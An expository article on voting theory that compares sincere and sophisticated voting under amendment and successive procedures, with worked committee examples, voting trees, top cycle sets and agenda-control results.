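# Sincere and Sophisticated Voting: Predicting the Outcome of a Fixed Amendment Agenda

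## How one voting order can give two winners

Voting theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Part of it deals with committees and legislatures that choose among several proposals by a series of majority votes. The members vote between two proposals, put the winner against the next one, and continue until one is left. The rules of the body fix the order in which the proposals come up.

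The same members, with the same preferences and the same voting order, can reach different decisions depending on how they vote. In what theorists call sincere voting, members support whichever proposal they like better at each step. In sophisticated voting, they look ahead to where each result would lead and vote with that in mind.

### Options, rankings and majorities

An *option* is one of the proposals the committee must choose from. The *status quo*, which is whatever stays in force if the committee adopts nothing, also counts as an option, even though nobody has to propose it. A bill with one amendment therefore gives three options: the amended bill, the original bill and no bill.

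Each member ranks the options from best to worst. The theory assumes that a member can compare any two options, and that a member who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. To avoid ties, it usually also assumes that the number of members is odd, nobody is indifferent between two options, and nobody abstains. Rankings don't record how strongly members prefer one option to another, so a slight preference for x over y counts the same as a strong one.

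To combine the voters' rankings, we compare the options two at a time. Option x *beats* option y if a majority of voters prefer x to y. This depends on the voters' preferences, not their ballots, so one option can beat another even if the group never votes between them. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed judging options by these pairwise comparisons. Condorcet also discovered that a group may have no such option. Its majority preferences can form a *cycle*, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first, even though every member's ranking is consistent.

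### An assembly of 99

Suppose a 99-member assembly is choosing among a bill (b), an amended version of the bill (a), and the status quo (q). The members fall into three blocs.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | b | q | a |
| 35 | a | b | q |
| 24 | q | a | b |

The 40 want the bill without the amendment, but would rather have no bill than the amended one. The 35 want the amended bill, but would take the original over nothing. The 24 want no bill, but prefer the amended version to the original. Miller (2015), in the teaching text *Complexities of Majority Voting*, attributes these three rankings to Southern Democrats, Northern Democrats and Republicans, in that order, in the US Congress of the 1950s. The bill would have given federal aid to schools, and the amendment would have denied it to segregated ones. The head counts here are invented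 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Comparing the options in pairs gives the following.

| Result | Who makes up the majority | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | the 35 and the 24 | 59 to 40 |
| b beats q | the 40 and the 35 | 75 to 24 |
| q beats a | the 40 and the 24 | 64 to 35 |

This is a cycle, and the assembly has no Condorcet winner. The cycle involves three different majorities, and each bloc belongs to exactly two of them. Miller points out that a cycle always requires at least three majorities with no member common to them all.

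The assembly uses the *amendment procedure*, in which two options go to a majority vote, the winner faces the next option, and the assembly adopts the winner of the final vote. In the simplest case, members first choose between the amended bill (a) and the original bill (b), and then between the winner and the status quo (q). On the floor, these two votes are usually yes-or-no questions about whether to adopt the amendment and then whether to pass the bill. The *voting order*, the sequence in which the options enter, is a, b, q.

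### Two ways to vote, two results

Under *sincere voting*, each member votes for whichever of the two current options they prefer, without considering later votes. At the first vote, the 35 and the 24 support a and the 40 support b, so the amendment passes by 59 to 40. The amended bill then loses to the status quo, q, by 64 to 35, because only the 35 prefer it. The assembly passes nothing, although 75 of its 99 members preferred the original bill to the status quo.

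Under *sophisticated voting*, a member supports, at each vote, the side that leads to the final result they prefer, given that everyone else does the same. Nothing follows the last vote, so members vote there for the option they prefer. In that vote, a would lose to q by 64 to 35, while b would defeat q by 75 to 24. Adopting the amendment therefore leads to q and rejecting it leads to b, so members who foresee this treat the first vote as a choice between the original bill and no bill.

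| Members | Sincere first vote | Sophisticated first vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (b, q, a) | b | b |
| 35 (a, b, q) | a | **b** |
| 24 (q, a, b) | a | a |
| Result | a wins, 59 to 40 | b wins, 75 to 24 |

The amendment fails 75 to 24, and the bill then passes 75 to 24. The tallies match because the members were in effect voting on the same question both times.

Only the 35 vote differently. They vote against a, even though they like it best, because it cannot win. If the amended bill passed the first vote, 64 members would reject it at the second. The 35 can still influence whether they get their second choice or their third, and by voting for b they get their second.

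The other blocs have no reason to change their votes. The 40 get their first choice. The 24 get their last choice but cannot prevent it, because they already vote for a at the first vote, and switching to b would only enlarge the majority against them. The 24 also show that a sophisticated voter need not vote insincerely. They prefer a to b, and choosing a at the first vote also leads to q, so they vote for a whether they are sincere or sophisticated.

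Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, use a version of the example with one legislator for each ranking, in which the bill's opponent introduces the amendment. Theorists call this a killer amendment because its adoption causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. A legislator who shares the 35's ranking and votes sincerely for the amendment helps an adversary bring about the result that legislator likes least. Finocchiaro and Jenkins reasonably doubt that many legislators would knowingly do this, though they allow that some do when constituents care a great deal about the amendment.

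Insincere ballots do not always change the winner. Miller considers a variant in which the 24 opponents of the bill rank the original bill second and the amended bill last (q, b, a). Then b would be the Condorcet winner, beating a by 64 to 35 and q by 75 to 24, and sincere voting would adopt it by those margins. Under sophisticated voting, the 24 would support the amendment even though they like the amended bill least, hoping to defeat the bill once it is amended, and the 35 who like the amended bill best would oppose the amendment. The original bill would still win, although 59 of the 99 members would vote against their own preference between a and b.

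### What "sophisticated" means exactly

The phrase "given that everyone else does the same" needs some care, because in an assembly of 99 a single vote rarely changes the result. Suppose all 99 members vote for a, and then all 99 vote for a again, this time against q. No member acting alone can change the result, so in a weak sense nobody has made a mistake, even though 64 of them prefer q to a.

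In the textbook *Models in Political Economy*, Osborne (2025) deals with this by imposing two requirements. First, the votes must form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that at every point in the sequence, even those the assembly never reaches, no member could get a better final result by changing votes while the others keep to theirs. Second, no member may use a weakly dominated strategy at any point. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. At the last vote, supporting the option one likes less is weakly dominated, because it never helps and does harm whenever the other members divide evenly. The second requirement therefore rules out the unanimous vote for a, leaving only the result already worked out for the 99-member assembly, in which b is adopted.

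Sophisticated voting in this sense involves no bargaining, so the 35 need no promise from the 40, who owe them nothing afterwards. Miller therefore distinguishes it from logrolling, in which members with different priorities agree to trade votes and must trust each other to deliver. Miller usually writes "strategic" where Farquharson wrote "sophisticated", but the two words generally mean the same thing in the literature on these procedures.

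### Where the distinction comes from

According to Miller's *Voting* (1988), an entry for a dictionary of economics, writers after Condorcet alternately forgot and rediscovered his cycle until the late 1940s, when the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow published their work. Black began the formal study of committees that decide by a sequence of pairwise votes. In a 1948 article, he described what he called "ordinary committee procedure": members propose a motion and then an amendment, vote between the two, and put the winner against any further amendment. Ten years later he gathered his results in *The Theory of Committees and Elections*.

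Robin Farquharson introduced the distinction between sincere and sophisticated voting. He wrote a doctoral thesis on voting procedures at Oxford in the 1950s and published it in 1969 as *Theory of Voting*. A Roman senate case described by Pliny the Younger inspired the book. Farquharson gave the amendment procedure its present name, defined sincere voting for such procedures, and asked what would happen if every member voted in the strategically best way. To find the answer, he eliminated dominated strategies round after round. This method is laborious even for small cases, and Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, notes that Farquharson's analysis stopped at three options. Later theorists extended it to any number of options, mostly by the easier method of solving the last votes first.

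### What a forecaster has to know

Forecasting the outcome of such a sequence requires the procedure, the voting order, the members' preferences and a model of how they vote. Changing any one of these can change the winner in the 99-member assembly.

The procedure determines which votes can take place and what each result leads to. Many European parliaments instead use the successive procedure, in which members vote yes or no on one option at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. With the order a, b, q, sophisticated members would adopt a, because rejecting it would lead to b, and 59 of them prefer a to b.

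The voting order in the amendment procedure determines which options face each other. If a and q met first and b entered last, sincere members would choose q over a and then b over q, by 75 to 24. A legislature that follows the standard procedure would not allow that order, since some version of the bill always faces the status quo at the final vote, but a committee with looser rules might.

Preferences are usually the hardest input to get. The forecaster can name the winner under either model of voting by knowing only which option in each pair beats the other. Full rankings are needed only to predict the tallies and to see which members would have to switch. But past votes are a poor guide even to the pairs. The amendment procedure takes m − 1 votes on m options, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so with three options the votes cover only two of the three pairs. If the assembly voted sincerely,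 the record shows that a beat b and q beat a, but not how b would do against q, which the sophisticated prediction depends on. A record of sophisticated voting is worse, because it shows b winning twice, each time by 75 to 24, and an observer who took those ballots for preferences would wrongly conclude that b was the Condorcet winner and that there was no cycle.

The two predictions differ in what they assume about the voters. The sincere prediction assumes only that members know their own preferences. The sophisticated prediction also assumes that the 35 know enough about their colleagues to foresee that the amended bill would fail and the original would pass, and that they are willing to vote in public against an amendment they favour. A forecaster who accepts both of these further assumptions should predict b, while one who thinks the 35 will all vote for the amendment anyway should predict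 q.

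## Writing the rules down as a voting tree

To predict a winner, a forecaster first has to turn the assembly's written rules into a *voting tree*, a diagram of every vote that could take place. The tree splits at each vote into two branches, one for each result, and every path through it ends in a decision. Kleiner and Moldovanu (2021), in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, note that practically all democratic parliaments choose among several options through a series of two-way votes, so a tree can describe procedures that otherwise look different.

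Horan defines such a tree by three conditions. Each end point carries exactly one option, every option appears at one or more end points, and each voting point carries a list of the options that members can still reach from it. Most of the forecaster's work is keeping these lists, starting with the full list and working out which options the assembly could still adopt after each possible result of a vote. The wording of the question may help, but Osborne points out that it isn't part of the tree. A motion to drop a and a motion to keep only b and q are the same vote if their results lead to the same points in the tree.

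### The amendment tree

The tree for the 99-member assembly starts with the list {a, b, q} and a vote between a and b. If a wins, the list shrinks to {a, q}, and if b wins, it shrinks to {b, q}. A second vote then decides between the two remaining alternatives.

The k options are numbered x₁ to xₖ in the order they enter. The assembly first votes between x₁ and x₂, then between the winner and x₃, and so on until the remaining option faces xₖ. Each vote removes exactly one option, so the assembly always takes k − 1 votes, and an option that wins an earlier vote can still lose a later one. In the standard procedure xₖ is the status quo, so the surviving version of the bill still has to defeat it in the last vote.

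When one member moves a bill, another moves an amendment to it, and a third moves an amendment to the amendment, there are four options: the bill with the altered amendment (x₁), the bill with the original amendment (x₂), the bill without any amendment (x₃) and the status quo (x₄). Members vote on the newest motion first and work back to the bill.

| Vote | Question on the floor | Options in contest |
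|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alter the amendment? | x₁ against x₂ |
| 2 | Add the amendment to the bill? | winner of vote 1 against x₃ |
| 3 | Pass the bill? | winner of vote 2 against x₄ |

The tree has one voting point at the top, two below it and four in the bottom row. If members alter the amendment, the list becomes {x₁, x₃, x₄}. Adding the altered amendment to the bill then leaves {x₁, x₄}, and rejecting it leaves {x₃, x₄}. If members don't alter the amendment, the list becomes {x₂, x₃, x₄}. Adding the amendment to the bill then leaves {x₂, x₄}, and rejecting it leaves {x₃, x₄}. The list {x₃, x₄} appears twice because rejecting the amendment leaves the plain bill, whether or not members altered the amendment first. Of the eight end points, one is x₁, one is x₂, two are x₃ and four are the status quo, x₄.

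Each further option doubles the number of end points, and a full tree for k options has 2^(k−1) − 1 voting points, or 127 for eight options. Voting points with the same list lead to the same later votes, and merging them leaves k(k − 1)/2, or 28 for eight options. Each remaining voting point matches one pair of options, which is why the pairwise majorities are enough to determine a winner.

### The successive procedure

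The *successive procedure* has a simpler tree. Members vote yes or no on one option at a time until one wins a majority. If all the others fail, the last option wins without a separate vote.

From the full list, a yes leads to x₁ and a no leads to {x₂, …, xₖ}, where the next vote is on x₂. The tree is therefore a single chain of k − 1 voting points, or seven for eight options. A yes eliminates all the other options, so the assembly may need just one vote, and only x₁ is sure to get its own.

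Horan explains in *Agendas with Priority* that adding an option at the end of the order also changes the two trees differently. In the amendment procedure, members vote between the new option and whichever option would otherwise have won. In the successive procedure, they vote between the new option and the one that used to be last, and only if they haven't already adopted an earlier option.

Rasch (1995), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, surveyed 18 West European parliaments and found the successive procedure in 14 of them: Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, France, Germany, Austria, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece. Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom used the amendment procedure, as does the US Congress. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) give the same two lists in a computer science paper also titled *Parliamentary Voting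 Procedures*.

Such a list is only a reasonable first guess about a parliament. Outside Scandinavia, Rasch relied mainly on country specialists and did not examine the votes closely, so he could not tell how strictly each parliament followed its main procedure. He found departures extremely rare in Norway, but they are common enough in Congress to need separate trees.

### One assembly, four predictions

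As before, 40 of the 99 members prefer b to q to a, 35 prefer a to b to q, and 24 prefer q to a to b. The voting order is still a, b, q. In both procedures, if a loses the first vote, the assembly chooses between b and q. The trees differ only in what happens if a wins. Under the amendment procedure, a must then face q, while under the successive procedure, the assembly adopts a immediately.

Sincere voting needs a fresh definition for the successive procedure, because a vote on a alone doesn't put two options against each other. Bredereck and colleagues' version of the procedure counts a member as a yes only if the member prefers the option to every other option still left. (Theorists dispute how to define sincere voting on some other trees, as Miller (2010), in *Agendas and sincerity*, discusses.)

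| Procedure | Voting | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Sincere | a beats b, 59 to 40 | q beats a, 64 to 35 | q |
| Amendment | Sophisticated | b beats a, 75 to 24 | b beats q, 75 to 24 | b |
| Successive | Sincere | a fails, 35 to 64 | b passes, 75 to 24 | b |
| Successive | Sophisticated | a passes, 59 to 40 | none | a |

The first two rows show the results already worked out for the amendment procedure. With sincere voting, the 24 help pass the amendment and then help defeat the amended bill. With sophisticated voting, the 35 give up a to get b.

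In the successive procedure, sincere members compare a with all the remaining options. The 24 now vote against a, because q is still available and they like it best. Only the 35 support a, so it fails. The 24 then lose the vote between b and q, and the assembly adopts b, the option they like least.

Sophisticated members of the 24 foresee that rejecting a would lead to b, so they vote yes to a as the lesser evil. The 35 also vote yes, this time for their real favourite. This is safe because no later vote gives the other 64 members a chance to replace a with q. The assembly adopts a by 59 to 40, even though q would beat it by 64 to 35.

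So the same 99 people can end up with any of the three options. The procedure also determines which bloc has to vote against its sincere choice. It is the 35-person bloc under the amendment procedure and the 24-person bloc under the successive one.

Rasch uses the same kind of cycle to describe a minority government facing a divided opposition. The government wants its own bill, but would rather keep the status quo than accept the opposition's version. He concludes that the successive procedure generally helps governments pass their bills. In the 99-member assembly, with the 40-member group as the government, that is true only if members vote sincerely. Switching to the successive procedure then changes the outcome from q to b, the government's bill. If members are sophisticated, the switch changes the outcome from b to a, the version the government likes least.

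The procedure can change the outcome even without a cycle. In an example from Bredereck and colleagues, three voters rank three options a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Under sincere voting, the amendment procedure selects a, the Condorcet winner. The successive procedure with the order a, b, c selects b, because only one voter ranks a first, so a fails, and b then defeats c by two votes to one. Sophisticated voters would adopt a under both procedures, since Osborne proves that they choose a Condorcet winner, where there is one, on any tree of two-way majority votes. Misreading the procedure therefore makes the sincere prediction wrong more often than the sophisticated one.

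### Agendas that fit neither pattern

Early work on voting orders found that whoever sets the agenda can nearly dictate the result if members vote sincerely, but has much less power if they vote strategically. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that this work considered only amendment agendas, while legislatures and committees, including Congress, often use other kinds. When they allowed every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda had more influence on the result, even when members voted strategically.

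One of their congressional examples, which Horan also uses, involves two amendments that cannot both apply to the same bill. Let c be the bill with the first amendment, d the bill with the second, b the unamended bill and q the status quo. Members vote on the first amendment. If they adopt it, the second is dropped without a vote. If they reject it, they vote on the second. Either way, the final vote is between the resulting bill and the status quo. The first vote reduces the list {c, d, b, q} to either {c, q} or {d, b, q}, and the second reduces {d, b, q} to either {d, q} or {b, q}. Members therefore choose the version of the bill by the successive procedure, then hold the final vote as in an amendment agenda.

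A forecaster who mistook this for an ordinary amendment agenda could predict the wrong winner. Suppose every version of the bill would defeat the status quo, q, and majorities prefer c to d, d to b, and b to c. On the real tree, sophisticated members see that adopting the first amendment leads to c and rejecting it leads to d, so they adopt it and pass c. On an amendment tree with the order c, d, b, q, the winner of the first vote, between c and d, would next face b. Since c would lose to b and d would defeat it, members would in effect be choosing between b and d in the first vote, and the forecaster would predict d.

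Two amendments that can apply together produce another tree, with five options: the bill with both amendments, with only the first, with only the second, or with neither, and the status quo. Members vote three times, once on each amendment and once on the bill, whereas an amendment agenda for five options would take four votes. With n such amendments there are 2ⁿ versions of the bill but only n + 1 votes, so the forecaster has to list complete outcomes, not just the motions on the order paper.

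Horan defines a broader class, *simple agendas*, that includes both standard procedures and these two congressional trees. First, members in a simple agenda face the same question whenever the same options remain, regardless of the earlier votes. Second, options that are safe at one vote come up for elimination only after members have settled the contest among the options at risk. Only the amendment and successive trees meet both conditions when there are three options, but nine shapes do when there are four. Practicing on three-option examples can therefore make a forecaster too confident in the two standard trees.

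Horan's other examples include a club that votes on its new bylaws one at a time. Two bylaws give four possible rulebooks, and each appears at only one end point of the tree. In the Swiss parliament, members vote first between the proposals that differ least. If there are four amendments, numbered by similarity, and the middle two are closest, members first vote between 2 and 3. If 2 wins, it faces 1 next, but if 3 wins, it faces 4. The rule fixes every pairing in advance, yet no single list of options describes the order, even though Rasch's survey classifies Switzerland as an amendment-procedure country.

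A few real agendas fall outside the class. For instance, members may vote on whether to divide a bill into parts. If they refuse, the same outcomes remain possible, but they face a different question. Congress also sometimes works on a bill and a substitute for it in parallel before choosing between them, which breaks the condition about safe options. The forecaster can still draw a tree for either case, but has to include the procedural vote in the first and follow the two texts separately in the second.

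### Checks before relying on the tree

Drawing a voting tree from the rulebook means assuming that the order of votes won't change. In 14 of the 18 parliaments in Rasch's survey, a floor majority could change the order that the presiding officer proposed. The exceptions were France, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. In Denmark and Iceland, a group of members had to request the change. Rasch expects few open disputes over the order, because presiding officers try to propose one that a majority will accept.

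Until someone settles the order, the forecaster should treat it as unknown, though local conventions may narrow the possibilities. Many of these parliaments vote on the most extreme proposal first, and Italy's rules start with the amendment most contrary to the bill. Portugal's rules refer instead to the order in which members submitted their proposals.

Only eight of the 18 parliaments always voted on the status quo last. The others usually aimed to put the government's bill last, sometimes in the form a committee had given it. Under the amendment procedure, a final vote against the status quo prevents the assembly from adopting an option that loses to it. A different order can allow that outcome. If the 99 members voted sincerely in the order b, q, a, they would choose b over q and then a over b, adopting an option that 64 of them like less than the status quo. Under the successive procedure,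 this can happen even when the status quo is last, because an earlier option can win without ever facing it.

The forecaster also needs to know when the list of options closes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Amending Process in the Senate*, US senators may propose an amendment to a bill and an amendment to that amendment, but not a further amendment to the second one. They can offer from three to 11 amendments, depending on the kinds of amendment and the order in which senators get the floor. Horan notes that some legislatures require amendments to be relevant to the pending proposals. Such rules limit which options can be added but don't close the list.

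A late amendment adds a branch to the voting tree, and even the possibility of one can change how sophisticated members vote at the start. If amendments can still be added, the forecaster should say which options the prediction assumes.

Ties are easy to overlook because the theory usually assumes an odd number of voters, but absences and abstentions can leave an even number in a real assembly. The forecaster then has to write down which option wins a tie. If the presiding officer has a casting vote, that officer's preferences decide it. If a tied motion fails, a tie on an amendment favours the unamended bill and a tie on the bill favours the status quo. Under this rule, the same two options could tie at two points in a tree and produce different winners, depending on which one the motion proposed.

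It also helps to record the majority required at each vote. Parliaments often require more than a simple majority for constitutional changes, so such a change may fail even if more members support it than oppose it.

### Recognising a misread procedure

A good way to test the tree is to trace an earlier decision made under the same rules. The forecaster lists the options from the record and tries to follow the votes from the top of the tree to the end. If the assembly took a vote that isn't in the tree, or skipped one that the tree requires, either the forecaster has misread the rules or the assembly has departed from them.

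Counting the votes is often enough to catch the mistake. An amendment agenda for five options always takes four votes. If the assembly stopped after two because an option had won a majority, the procedure was probably successive. If it held exactly three, two on amendments and one on the bill, the amendments were probably compatible. An option dropped without a vote is another warning sign, since an amendment agenda puts every option to at least one vote.

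Voting on a law article by article can look like the successive procedure because members answer a series of yes-or-no questions in both. But in the successive procedure, approving an option ends the choice among the options, while approving an article only moves the assembly on to the next one. Rasch warns that this resemblance may have led to errors in his own survey.

A forecaster who mistakes one procedure for the other may not be able to detect the error from the tallies alone. In the 99-member assembly, sincere members under the amendment procedure and sophisticated members under the successive procedure both produce a first vote of 59 to 40 for a, with the same people on each side. If the presiding officer then asks members whether to pass the amended bill, the assembly is using the amendment procedure, and sincere members will reject the bill. If the presiding officer instead declares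 a adopted, the assembly is using the successive procedure, and the 24 voted for a only to keep b from winning. A forecaster who confused the procedures would therefore also misjudge whether the 24 had voted sincerely.

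## Predicting the result of sincere voting

To predict the result of sincere voting under the amendment procedure, a forecaster first works out which option would win a vote between each pair. The forecaster then follows the voting order from the start, matching the winner of each vote against the next option on the agenda.

### Tracing the winner

Suppose three voters have to choose among four options, w, x, y and z.

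| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | w | x | y | z |
| 3 | x | y | z | w |

Miller uses these rankings, with different letters, in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. Four options form six pairs. Each row of the next table gives one option's results against the other three.

| | against w | against x | against y | against z |
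|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w** | – | wins 2–1 | wins 2–1 | loses 1–2 |
| **x** | loses 1–2 | – | wins 3–0 | wins 2–1 |
| **y** | loses 1–2 | loses 0–3 | – | wins 2–1 |
| **z** | wins 2–1 | loses 1–2 | loses 1–2 | – |

No row contains three wins, so there is no Condorcet winner. If there were one, the forecaster could predict that it would win under any voting order, because it would beat the alternative it faced on entering and every later one. Without one, the outcome depends on the order, which in this example is x, w, z, y.

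| Vote | Contest | Winner | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x against w | w | voters 1 and 2 |
| 2 | w against z | z | voters 1 and 3 |
| 3 | z against y | y | voters 2 and 3 |

The committee adopts y, although all three voters prefer x to y. They never get to vote between the two, because w eliminates x at the first vote. Option w would also have beaten y, but it loses to z before y enters. (Sophisticated voters would adopt w in the same order.)

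### What the forecaster needs to know about preferences

The calculation uses only the winner of each pair. Suppose voter 2 swaps x and y, and now ranks the options w, y, x, z. Option x still beats y, by 2–1 instead of 3–0, and no other pairwise result changes, so sincere voting still selects y. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, works through this second set of rankings with different letters and the first two options in the opposite order, and gets the same winner.

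Gaps in the table can't safely be filled by inference, because any pattern of wins and losses can arise from some set of consistent individual rankings. Here, for example, w beats x and x beats z, but w doesn't beat z. Miller explains the proof, which David McGarvey published in 1953. For each pair in which one option, say x, is supposed to beat another, say y, McGarvey adds two voters. The first ranks x first, y second and the other options below them. The second ranks those other options in reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Repeating this for all the pairs produces the whole pattern, with 12 voters for four options. Every contest is then decided by two votes, so a thirteenth voter can make the number odd without changing any result.

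Only three of the six pairs in the table come to a vote in the order x, w, z, y, so those are the ones worth checking carefully. Which later pairs come to a vote depends on the earlier results. A mistake about any one of the three would change the predicted winner. If x beat w, x would go on to beat z and y and win. If w beat z, w would go on to beat y and win. If z beat y, z would win. A mistake about any one of the other three pairs would leave the prediction at y.

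### Why it helps to enter late

An option that enters late has fewer contests to win. As Yang notes, the winner must beat every option that enters after it, so we can quickly rule out any option that loses to a later one. In the order x, w, z, y, option x loses to w, w loses to z and z loses to y, so only y can win.

Moving an option later can never turn it from a winner into a loser, provided the other options keep their relative order and members vote sincerely. Suppose an option v wins in some order. It must have beaten s, the survivor of the earlier votes, and then every option that followed. If v moves to a later place, s still survives the votes before v's old place, so when v enters it meets either s or one of the options it has moved behind. It beat all of these in the original order, along with the options still to come, so it wins again. If v originally entered first, there was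 no s, but v still wins because it beat every other option.

The move can also make a losing option win. In the order x, w, y, z, option y enters third and loses to w, and z then beats w. If y and z trade places, y wins. But an option that enters last can still lose. In the order y, z, w, x, option y beats z, w beats y, and w then beats x.

When three options form a cycle, sincere voting always selects the one that enters last. One of the first two beats the other, and because every option in a cycle loses to one of the others, the winner must lose to the third. Under the standard procedure for a bill with one amendment, the status quo enters last, so it wins if it forms a cycle with the original and amended bills. Redrafting the bill doesn't help its supporters. Miller considers what would have happened if the sponsors of the school aid bill had included the ban on aid to segregated schools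 from the start and an opponent had moved to remove it. The first vote would still have been between the same two versions, so the version with the ban would again have won and then lost to the status quo.

### Which options can win in some order

The *top cycle set* is the smallest set of options each of which beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that option. Otherwise it has at least three members, and a cycle passes through all of them. In Osborne's equivalent definition, an option belongs to the set if it beats every other option either directly or through a chain. For example, y beats w through a chain if y beats z and z beats w.

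To find the set, the forecaster can start with the option that wins the most pairs, since it always belongs, then add every option that beats it, then every option that beats any already included, and so on until there are no more to add. In the four-option example, the forecaster starts with x and adds w, which beats x; then z, which beats w; and finally y, which beats z, so the set contains all four options.

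*Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller, 1977) gives the main result about sincere voting in the amendment procedure, which is that the options that can win under some voting order are exactly the members of the top cycle set.

One half of the proof shows that nothing outside the set can win. The first member of the set to enter beats every outsider it meets, so only another member can replace it. The same is true of each replacement, so the last survivor must be a member. Adding, dropping or moving outsiders therefore never changes the result, and a forecaster who has found the set can ignore the rest of the list.

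The other half shows that every member can win. Starting from any member, we can list the options along the cycle, so that each beats the next, until the list includes the whole set. If we reverse the list and use it as the voting order, each new option beats the winner of the previous vote, so the chosen member enters last and wins. Starting from y, the list is y, z, w, x, and its reverse is x, w, z, y, the voting order in the example.

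Four options can enter in 24 orders. In this example w wins in ten of them, x and z in six each, and y in only two, which differ only in whether x or w comes first. Being in the top cycle set therefore says little about how likely an option is to win. It doesn't say much for the option's merits either, since the set includes y, which everyone likes less than x. (The uncovered set, a narrower set that theorists proposed later, leaves y out.)

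Miller adds a restriction that is useful when the order is known. If there is no Condorcet winner, neither of the first two members of the top cycle to enter the voting can win. One loses to the other, which must then lose to a member that enters later. If all four options are in the top cycle, the winner must be the third or fourth to enter.

Miller's 1977 result also assumes that any order is possible and that the winner of each vote enters the next. Rules that keep the status quo for the final vote limit the possible orders, and when Congress works on a bill and a substitute in parallel, the winner of one vote may not be in the next. The forecaster can still trace the sincere result vote by vote, but some members of the top cycle set may be unable to win. For instance, if the four options met in two separate contests and the winners then faced each other, the adopted option would have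 to beat two others, which only w and x do. Option w would win in two of the three possible pairings and x in the third.

### Policies as points in a space

Many options, such as budgets, differ by degree. Suppose the three voters form a town council that sets the budgets for parks and libraries, in millions. Voter 1 wants to spend 5 on parks and 3 on libraries, voter 2 wants 17 and 3, and voter 3 wants 11 and 13. Each prefers whichever proposal is closer, in a straight line, to their own ideal.

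| Proposal (parks, libraries) | Distance from voter 1's ideal | Distance from voter 2's ideal | Distance from voter 3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (11, 7) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| w (11, 0) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| z (0, 7) | 6.4 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| y (21, 19) | 22.6 | 16.5 | 11.7 |

These distances produce the same rankings as in the four-option example. In the order x, w, z, y, three majority votes move the council from a moderate budget to one that spends more on both parks and libraries than any member wants.

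In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. The theorem concerns a space with at least two dimensions in which every point is a possible proposal and voters prefer points closer to their ideals. If no point is a Condorcet winner, a single cycle includes every point in the space. A chain of proposals, each of which beats the one before, then leads from any point to any other. Someone who knows the voters' preferences and controls the agenda could use such a chain to reach any result. Miller notes in *Voting* that spaces with more than one dimension almost never have a Condorcet winner, so the theorem's condition is usually met.

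*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to preferences that don't depend on distance. Voters need only have continuous preferences, with no two voters' preferences coinciding locally. Under these weaker conditions, an agenda can still lead to almost any point, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

The theorem assumes that voters vote sincerely, without looking ahead to later votes. In the council, voter 1 helps z defeat w at the second vote because z is 0.3 closer than w, but the next vote leads to y, which is 22.6 away. An agenda setter who relies on a long chain of proposals needs voters to keep making this kind of choice without noticing the pattern.

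The agenda setter's power is limited even when voters are short-sighted. *Limits on Agenda Control* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) studies these limits using the "yolk", a central region whose size depends on how the voters' ideals are spread out. It finds that a sequence of votes is much easier to move towards the centre than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The council's budget is a small example of this asymmetry, since getting from x to y took two intermediate proposals, but a single unanimous vote would bring the council back to x.

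McKelvey's result is about the agendas someone could design, so it matters most while members can still add proposals. Once the list and order are final, the council can adopt only w, x, y or z, and the forecaster can trace the votes as before.

### When a ballot separates sets of options

Sincere voting is harder to define when a vote separates groups of options. Suppose members can add either, both or neither of two amendments, g and h, to a bill. A vote on g separates the two versions that include it from the two that don't. A member may like one version in each group and dislike the others, so it is unclear which vote would be sincere.

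Farquharson proposed that members compare the best option on each side, leaving out any option that stays available whichever side wins. This exclusion matters even in the 99-member assembly. The 24 who like the status quo best can still get it whether or not the amendment passes, so they set it aside, compare a with b, and vote for a. Osborne defines a similar rule, "optimistically sincere" voting, in which members compare the best result that could follow from each side without leaving anything out. For the 24, the best result is the status quo on both sides, so the rule doesn't determine how they should vote.

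In the next example, three members all prefer any version of the bill to the status quo, and they rank the four versions as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h only | both | g only | neither |
| 2 | neither | both | g only | h only |
| 3 | both | h only | g only | neither |

The bill with both amendments, g and h, is the Condorcet winner. The members vote on g first. Under Farquharson's definition, members 1 and 2 vote against g because their favourite versions of the bill don't include it, and g fails 2–1. Members 1 and 3 then vote to add h, and the bill passes with h only, even though two of the three members prefer the bill with both amendments.

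Now suppose the members judge g by its effect on the current text, comparing the bill with g to the bill with neither amendment. Members 1 and 3 prefer the bill with g, so g passes 2–1. All three then vote to add h, and the Condorcet winner becomes law. Both ways of voting can arguably be called sincere, since neither requires members to predict how their colleagues will vote.

Thomas Schwartz and Nicholas Miller disagreed about which kind of definition to use. According to Miller's bibliography, *Papers on Agendas and Voting Procedures*, the exchange began with an appendix that Schwartz published in 2008. Schwartz objected that Farquharson's trees leave out real parliamentary information. They show the options that remain after each vote but not which proposal the members are voting on. Ordeshook and Schwartz's trees assign a single option, the "ostensive alternative", to each point, and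 a sincere member compares the options assigned to the two sides. If the ostensive alternative is the text as it would stand immediately after the vote, the second calculation above applies and g passes.

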